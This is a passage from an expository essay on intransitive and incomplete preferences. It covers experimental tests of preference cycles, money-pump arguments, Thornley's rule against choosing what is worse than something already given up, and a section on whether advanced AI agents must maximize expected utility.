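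Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), challenged even the first conclusion. They described an adviser who chooses between two of three possible places to meet a student and always picks the nearer one. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes from day to day. Over many meetings she chooses the first place over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, each two thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although her preferences are transitive on each day.

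They tested a different condition, the triangle inequality, which must hold if a person always chooses from some transitive ranking, even if the ranking changes:

p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1

They reanalyzed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found violations around 5 percent of the time, about as often as chance would produce. Small violations are weak evidence, as Tversky's subject with the 15 percent figure shows. For the $5.00, $4.25 and $4.00 gambles, that subject's sum is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit, but with 20 choices per pair the excess is only about one standard error.

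Passing the triangle inequality test does not prove that preferences are transitive. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, gave an example in which a third of people have preferences that form a cycle, a third have the reverse cycle, and a third have a transitive order. The group's combined choices pass the test even though two thirds of its members have cyclic preferences.

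Birnbaum instead presents each choice twice and uses the reversals to estimate how often people make errors. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, used this method on Tversky's gambles with hundreds of participants. Very few people repeated an intransitive pattern, although slightly more did when the experimenters showed probabilities as pictures without numbers.

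Butler and Pogrebna had more success with new gambles. They gave 100 Warwick undergraduates 11 sets of three gambles and presented every pair in each set twice. In the set that produced the most cycles, X paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. About 60 percent of participants chose in a cycle each time, and 26 of the 100 repeated the same one. But they preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, the opposite of what choosing the more probable winner would produce.

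Birnbaum reanalyzed these data, allowing for errors and for differences between people. He found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, where he estimated that 51, 34 and 38 percent of participants truly had cyclic preferences. The average over all 11 sets was 18 percent. The 51 percent estimate, for the set with X, Y and Z, is less reliable because his model fitted that set badly. The result is still notable because his methods had found few cycles elsewhere. The direction of the cycles also fits regret theory, which gives large differences between outcomes more than proportional weight, whereas choosing the more probable winner gives them no extra weight.

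Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to distinguish cyclic preferences from noise. People usually choose faster when their preference is stronger, so choices that are both less frequent and slower are probably mistakes. The researchers inferred a preference for x over y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within the limit at least as often as y. One participant's choices between gambles formed a cycle, with the preferred gamble in each pair chosen 65, 90 and 60 percent of the time, and all three preferences passed this test. Another participant's cycle had similar frequencies but did not pass.

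They applied the method to two existing experiments on gambles, one with 60 people making 960 choices each and another with 30 people making 200 each. Among the possible cycles where they could infer every preference, an average of 19 percent were truly intransitive in the first experiment and 14 percent in the second. If stronger preferences lead to faster choices and errors average out to zero, no model with transitive preferences and random errors can explain these cycles. This is the best evidence here that some cycles are real, and it answers Regenwetter and colleagues' objection because the method allows for rankings that change from one choice to the next.

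### Evidence for the weaker pony pattern

These experiments all concern cycles, so none tests the child's preferences directly. Tversky did not let his subjects say that they had no preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues distinguish their cycles from nontransitive indifference, which they treat as a source of noisy choices between options of nearly equal value.

The pony pattern violates a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least one half, p(x, z) must be at least the larger of the two. With the weights above, the child always takes the bell bicycle over the plain one and takes the plain one over the pony half the time. The condition therefore requires the child to always take the bell bicycle over the pony, but the child does so only 50.2 percent of the time. The pattern does satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, which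 requires p(x, z) to be at least the smaller of the two probabilities.

According to He and Natenzon, violations of the strong condition that satisfy the moderate one are a robust class of findings. This makes the pony pattern much more plausible than a full cycle as a description of real choices, but the effect of the bell would be very hard to measure. An experimenter would need about 160,000 choices between the bell bicycle and the pony before an advantage as small as 50.2 percent stood two standard errors above one half.

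## Whether the child can be led into a losing series of trades

Even if many people have preferences like the child's, those preferences could still be irrational. Philosophers often test this with a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept. Suppose the child owns the bell bicycle and a trader makes three offers:

1. The trader offers the pony for the bell bicycle. The child has no preference between them and accepts.
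2. The trader offers the plain bicycle for the pony. The child has no preference here either, and accepts.
3. The trader offers to fit a bell for a dollar. The child would rather have the bell than the dollar, and pays.

The child ends up with what they started with but is a dollar poorer. The child was already worse off after the second trade, having swapped a bicycle with a bell for one without. The third trade only replaces the loss of the bell with the loss of a dollar.

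The third trade requires only that the bell be worth more than a dollar to the child. The first two require the child to be willing to trade for something they don't prefer to what they have. At the second trade, the child must also compare the plain bicycle only with the pony, not with the bell bicycle they just gave up. At the first trade, the child must not look ahead, because anyone who knew about all three offers could see that they might end in a loss.

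The child doesn't have to accept the first two offers. A child who tossed a coin each time would keep the bell bicycle half the time, end up with the pony a quarter of the time, and lose the dollar only in the remaining quarter. The trader risks giving away a pony for a bicycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a scheme like this non-forcing and considers it an implausible way to exploit anyone.

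### The standard pump

The standard money pump needs a preference cycle. Gustafsson retells a story from 1955 in which a dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when the salaries are close, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays much more. Starting from the full professorship, the candidate pays $20 each time to move to the assistant post, then to the associate post, then back to the full professorship. The candidate ends up with the original contract and $60 less. Unlike the child, the candidate strictly prefers each new contract to the old one, even after paying for it.

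A candidate who looks ahead can still escape the losing series of trades. If there will be only three offers, the candidate can take the assistant post and stop, because continuing leads back to the full professorship with less money.

Gustafsson therefore moves the payment to the start. The dean first offers to go away for $20, leaving the candidate with the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant post. The candidate would accept the last offer. Refusing the associate post would therefore lead to the assistant post, which is worse, so the candidate would accept the associate post. This makes the first choice one between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post. The candidate prefers the full professorship less $20 and pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept the professorship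 for nothing.

### A pump without a cycle

The child has only one strict preference, so this pump does not work on the three presents. Gustafsson proposed a way round the problem in 2010, which Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, called the most interesting attempt so far to extend money pumps beyond cycles. It replaces the presents with gambles. In an updated version from Gustafsson's 2022 book, applied here to the child, someone draws a ball from an urn and each ticket pays out according to its colour:

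| Ticket | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bell bicycle | Plain bicycle | Pony |
| 2 | Plain bicycle | Pony | Bell bicycle |
| 3 | Pony | Bell bicycle | Plain bicycle |

Suppose the child is indifferent between the pony and each bicycle. If the ball is red, ticket 1 gives a better present than ticket 2. If it is green or blue, one ticket gives a pony and the other a bicycle, which the child considers equally good. Gustafsson assumes a dominance principle for gambles, which says that a rational agent prefers one gamble to another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some possible case. The child must then prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2. By the same reasoning, the child prefers ticket 2 to ticket 3 because of the blue ball, and ticket 3 to ticket 1 because of the green one.

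The child's preferences form a cycle, so the dean's method works. The child holds ticket 1, and the trader offers to go away for a cent. If the child refuses, the trader will offer ticket 2 and then, if necessary, ticket 3. The child foresees these offers and pays the cent.

The pump depends heavily on the dominance principle. If the three colours are equally likely, each ticket gives a one-third chance of each present. A child who cares only about those chances would consider the tickets equally good and have no reason to pay. Someone who defends intransitive indifference could therefore reject the principle, but that would be a serious drawback, since the principle looks very reasonable on its own.

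The pump also doesn't work if the pony is unranked. Dominance requires ticket 1 to be at least as good as ticket 2 for every colour, and an unranked pony is not at least as good as a bicycle. One could strengthen the principle so that a ticket is preferred if it is better for one colour and not worse for any other. But this would give the child cyclic preferences between tickets even though the child's strict preferences between presents are transitive, which is a good reason to reject the stronger principle.

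### A pump for unranked options

Gustafsson argues differently when preferences are incomplete. He agrees that a child who knows about the original three offers should refuse the first, because accepting it could lead to something worse than the bell bicycle but could not lead to anything the child prefers to the bicycle. He then designs a money pump that exploits this caution.

Suppose the child owns the bell bicycle and cannot rank it against a pony, with or without a saddle, even if keeping the bicycle costs a dollar or two. The trader makes up to four offers, and leaves as soon as the child accepts one:

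1. Keep the bell bicycle and pay $1.
2. Keep the bell bicycle and pay $2.
3. Swap the bell bicycle for a pony with a saddle.
4. Swap the bell bicycle for a pony without a saddle.

A child who refuses all four keeps the bell bicycle for free.

We can work backwards from the last offer, where the child has no preference between the bell bicycle and the plain pony and might take either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with the plain pony, which is worse than the saddled one, and cannot lead to anything the child prefers to the saddled pony. A cautious child therefore accepts the third offer. The second offer then amounts to a choice between the bicycle less $2 and the saddled pony, and the child might take either. Refusing the first offer thus risks paying $2 instead of $1, again with no chance of anything the child prefers, so the cautious child pays the $1.

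This money pump involves no preference cycle and allows the child to look ahead, but it assumes that the child cannot count on refusing the plain pony at the last offer.

### Refusing what is worse than something given up

The philosopher Elliot Thornley proposes that agents with incomplete preferences should never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Trading something away counts as turning it down.

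In the original three trades, the child may still swap the bell bicycle for the pony. But the child then refuses to swap the pony for the plain bicycle, because it is worse than the bell bicycle the child has given up, so the trader cannot go on to sell the child a bell. The pony remains unranked against both bicycles, and a child who had never owned the bell bicycle could still swap the pony for the plain one.

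The rule also blocks the four-offer pump. A child who has turned down the saddled pony will not later take the plain one, so the child can safely refuse the third offer. Similarly, a child who has refused to pay $1 will not later pay $2. Refusing the first offer therefore leaves the child with the saddled pony or with the bell bicycle for free, and neither is worse than paying a dollar for the bell bicycle.

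Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against a preference, as long as the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and looks ahead. Suppose the child turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the child prefers X to Y. This would go against a preference only if the child preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, the child would then prefer X to Z as well. Both remaining options would be worse than X, so a child who had looked ahead would not have turned X down.

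Without the condition about knowing the offers, the rule could forbid every available option. If the child takes the pony and it unexpectedly runs away, the only options left might be the plain bicycle or nothing, and both are worse than the bell bicycle. Thornley answers that a loss due to ignorance is not a sign of defective preferences.

The rule is less helpful to a child who is indifferent and accepts Gustafsson's dominance principle. At the last offer in the ticket pump, this child has already turned down ticket 2, so the rule forbids taking ticket 3, which is worse than ticket 2. The child must then keep ticket 1 despite preferring ticket 3. Whether the rule makes the child act against a preference therefore depends on whether the child's lack of preference is indifference or incompleteness.

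### Should past offers matter?

Suppose two children each own a pony. One traded a bicycle with a bell for it, and the other received it as a gift. If someone offers each child a plain bicycle for the pony, Thornley's rule requires the first to refuse but allows the second to accept, even though both have the same preferences and options.

Gustafsson rejects this kind of difference. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. The bell bicycle is gone, so it is a sunk cost. He considers a similar policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He accepts that this policy never requires acting against a preference, and that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required the policy. But he sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan when one has no preference for sticking to it.

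Sunk costs usually mislead people by making them choose something worse, such as sitting through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket. The child uses the past only to choose between options that the child's preferences leave open. If the child could reasonably toss a coin to make that choice, it is hard to see why the child couldn't rely on a memory instead.

This answers the practical worry, since a child who habitually follows the rule will not lose the dollar. It does not fully answer Gustafsson, who asks whether a rational child could break the rule. If breaking it is rational at the second trade, a rational child can still end up with the plain bicycle after giving up the better one. The remaining disagreement is over whether that possibility counts against the preferences themselves or only against a child who does nothing to prevent it.

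Another objection is that the rule makes the child behave as if their preferences were complete. After trading the bell bicycle for the pony, the child refuses the plain bicycle, as someone who preferred the pony would. As the child receives more offers, the rule determines their choice between more pairs of options.

But the child can still make trades that are hard to explain with a complete ranking. The child may swap the bell bicycle for the pony, swap it back, and then refuse a pony with a saddle. Trading in both directions suggests indifference, but an indifferent child should accept the pony once a saddle is added. An observer could reply that the child liked the bell bicycle best all along and gave it up only temporarily. But no single utility function can explain the child's choices if, on separate occasions, the child sometimes chooses the pony over the bell bicycle, sometimes chooses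 the plain bicycle over the pony, and always chooses the bell bicycle over the plain one.

This reply requires the rule to reset for each new series of trades. A child who took every past offer into account would have fewer and fewer choices left. Thornley's rule therefore needs a way to determine when one series ends and another begins.

### The dispute about artificial agents

Some AI safety researchers argue that advanced artificial agents will act as if they maximize expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any other agent is liable to choose a plan when a better one is available. In the post "There are no coherence theorems", Thornley denies that any theorem shows this. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's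 preferences fit an expected utility function exactly when they satisfy four conditions, including completeness, but it does not mention losses. One might use money pumps to defend the conditions, but this requires further assumptions, such as that the agent does not follow Thornley's rule.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with incomplete preferences still have a reason to complete them. In their example, John and David are choosing a pizza together. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They trade one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others, so anchovy corresponds to the pony in the child's case.

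A child who accepts a trade only for something they prefer avoids the original pump, because they refuse to swap the bell bicycle for the pony. But the child can miss an improvement. A child with the plain bicycle will not swap it for the pony, even if the trader would then swap the pony for the bell bicycle.

Wentworth and Lorell propose fixing this with a partly random commitment made in advance. Suppose the child is equally likely to start with the plain bicycle or the pony. The trader will offer the pony for the plain bicycle, and then the bell bicycle for the pony. A child who refuses both trades has an even chance of ending up with the plain bicycle or the pony. A child who commits to always accepting the first trade, and to accepting the second with probability one half, has an even chance of ending up with the bell bicycle or the pony. The chance of a pony is the same, but the child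 now gets the bell bicycle instead of the plain one. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences like the child's are unstable, because such commitments improve the results until the agent is maximizing a utility function. They present this as a sketch and list several open problems, including what happens if the two sides disagree about which offers are likely.

Thornley disagrees with *Why Not Subagents?* about how an agent with incomplete preferences trades. In a comment on the post, Thornley argues that refusing every trade one does not strictly prefer is only one possible policy. An agent could instead compare whole series of trades, rule out any that leads to something worse than another available series, and choose freely among the rest. A child who follows this policy and knows both offers never keeps the plain bicycle, because accepting both trades leads to the bicycle with a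 bell. The child can get the better bicycle without ranking the pony against either one.

Wentworth replied that agents often don't know which trades will be available. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. If there is an even chance that the trader will later offer the bell bicycle for the pony, the child can compare keeping the plain bicycle with a gamble between the bell bicycle and the pony. The child chooses the option they prefer, and if they have no preference, neither choice is a mistake. An agent that doesn't look ahead may miss the chance to get the bell bicycle, but it won't notice the loss and so has no reason to change its preferences.

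This is a good answer to the claim that agents will complete their own preferences, but something else could still complete them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process could shape a short-sighted agent so that it gets better results. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could do this, but says designers could also aim for incomplete preferences, which he hopes would make artificial agents easier to shut down. He also concedes that an agent with incomplete preferences may not object to completing them, since acquiring a preference for the pony over the bicycle would not lead it to choose anything it now considers worse. So an agent can avoid losses without complete preferences, but the need to avoid losses gives it no reason to keep them incomplete.

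### A puzzle with a single choice

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) raises a difficulty for incomplete preferences that involves only one choice, so there are no past offers to remember. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. She would not prefer giving up two marbles for four matchsticks to keeping what she has, and she would not prefer giving up two matchsticks for four marbles either. She isn't indifferent, because adding a fifth matchstick to the first trade would not make her prefer it.

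Someone now offers her a coin toss to decide between these two exchanges. Lederman calls this the Hard Game. On average she would gain one marble and one matchstick, and she would happily accept that gain if it were guaranteed. But she prefers neither possible result to what she has, so preferring the game would violate Negative Dominance, as in the rabbit and scooter example.

Lederman thinks it plausible that Mira need not value every gamble by its averages, because the average doesn't show that she gains one thing only by losing the other. His puzzle therefore uses averages only for gambles where a single attribute varies. It also uses a standard principle called Independence, which says that replacing part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the whole gamble equally good.

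The argument goes through two rolls of a four-sided die, with results written as changes in matchsticks and marbles:

| Roll | First game | Improved game |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | +4, 0 | +4, 0 |
| Two | −4, 0 | −4, +4 |
| Three | 0, +4 | 0, +4 |
| Four | 0, −4 | +4, −4 |

In the first game, rolls one and two together form an even gamble on four matchsticks, which Mira considers exactly as good as nothing. Rolls three and four form a similar gamble on marbles, which she also considers exactly as good as nothing. By Independence, she is indifferent between the first game and keeping what she has. The improved game adds four marbles to roll two and four matchsticks to roll four, so she prefers it to keeping what she has.

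The improved results can also be paired differently. On rolls two and three, Mira gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks on average. On rolls one and four, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles on average. These are the two results of the Hard Game, so by Independence the improved game and the Hard Game are equally good. Mira must therefore prefer the Hard Game to keeping what she has, although she prefers neither of its results.

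Thornley's rule does not help, because Mira has not turned anything down. She could reject Negative Dominance and accept the game. Both follow if she prefers one option to another exactly when it has higher expected utility on every utility function in a set. Or she could reject Independence. Lederman shows that this leaves a fairly strong theory of gambles, but he would still like an explanation of why Independence fails.

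A third response is that rational preferences must be complete, since the conflict does not arise for complete ones. Lederman thinks the puzzle gives this view some support, but not much. If neither exchange is better than, worse than or exactly as good as keeping what she has for Mira, and she knows it, he doubts that anyone could give her a reason to form a preference.
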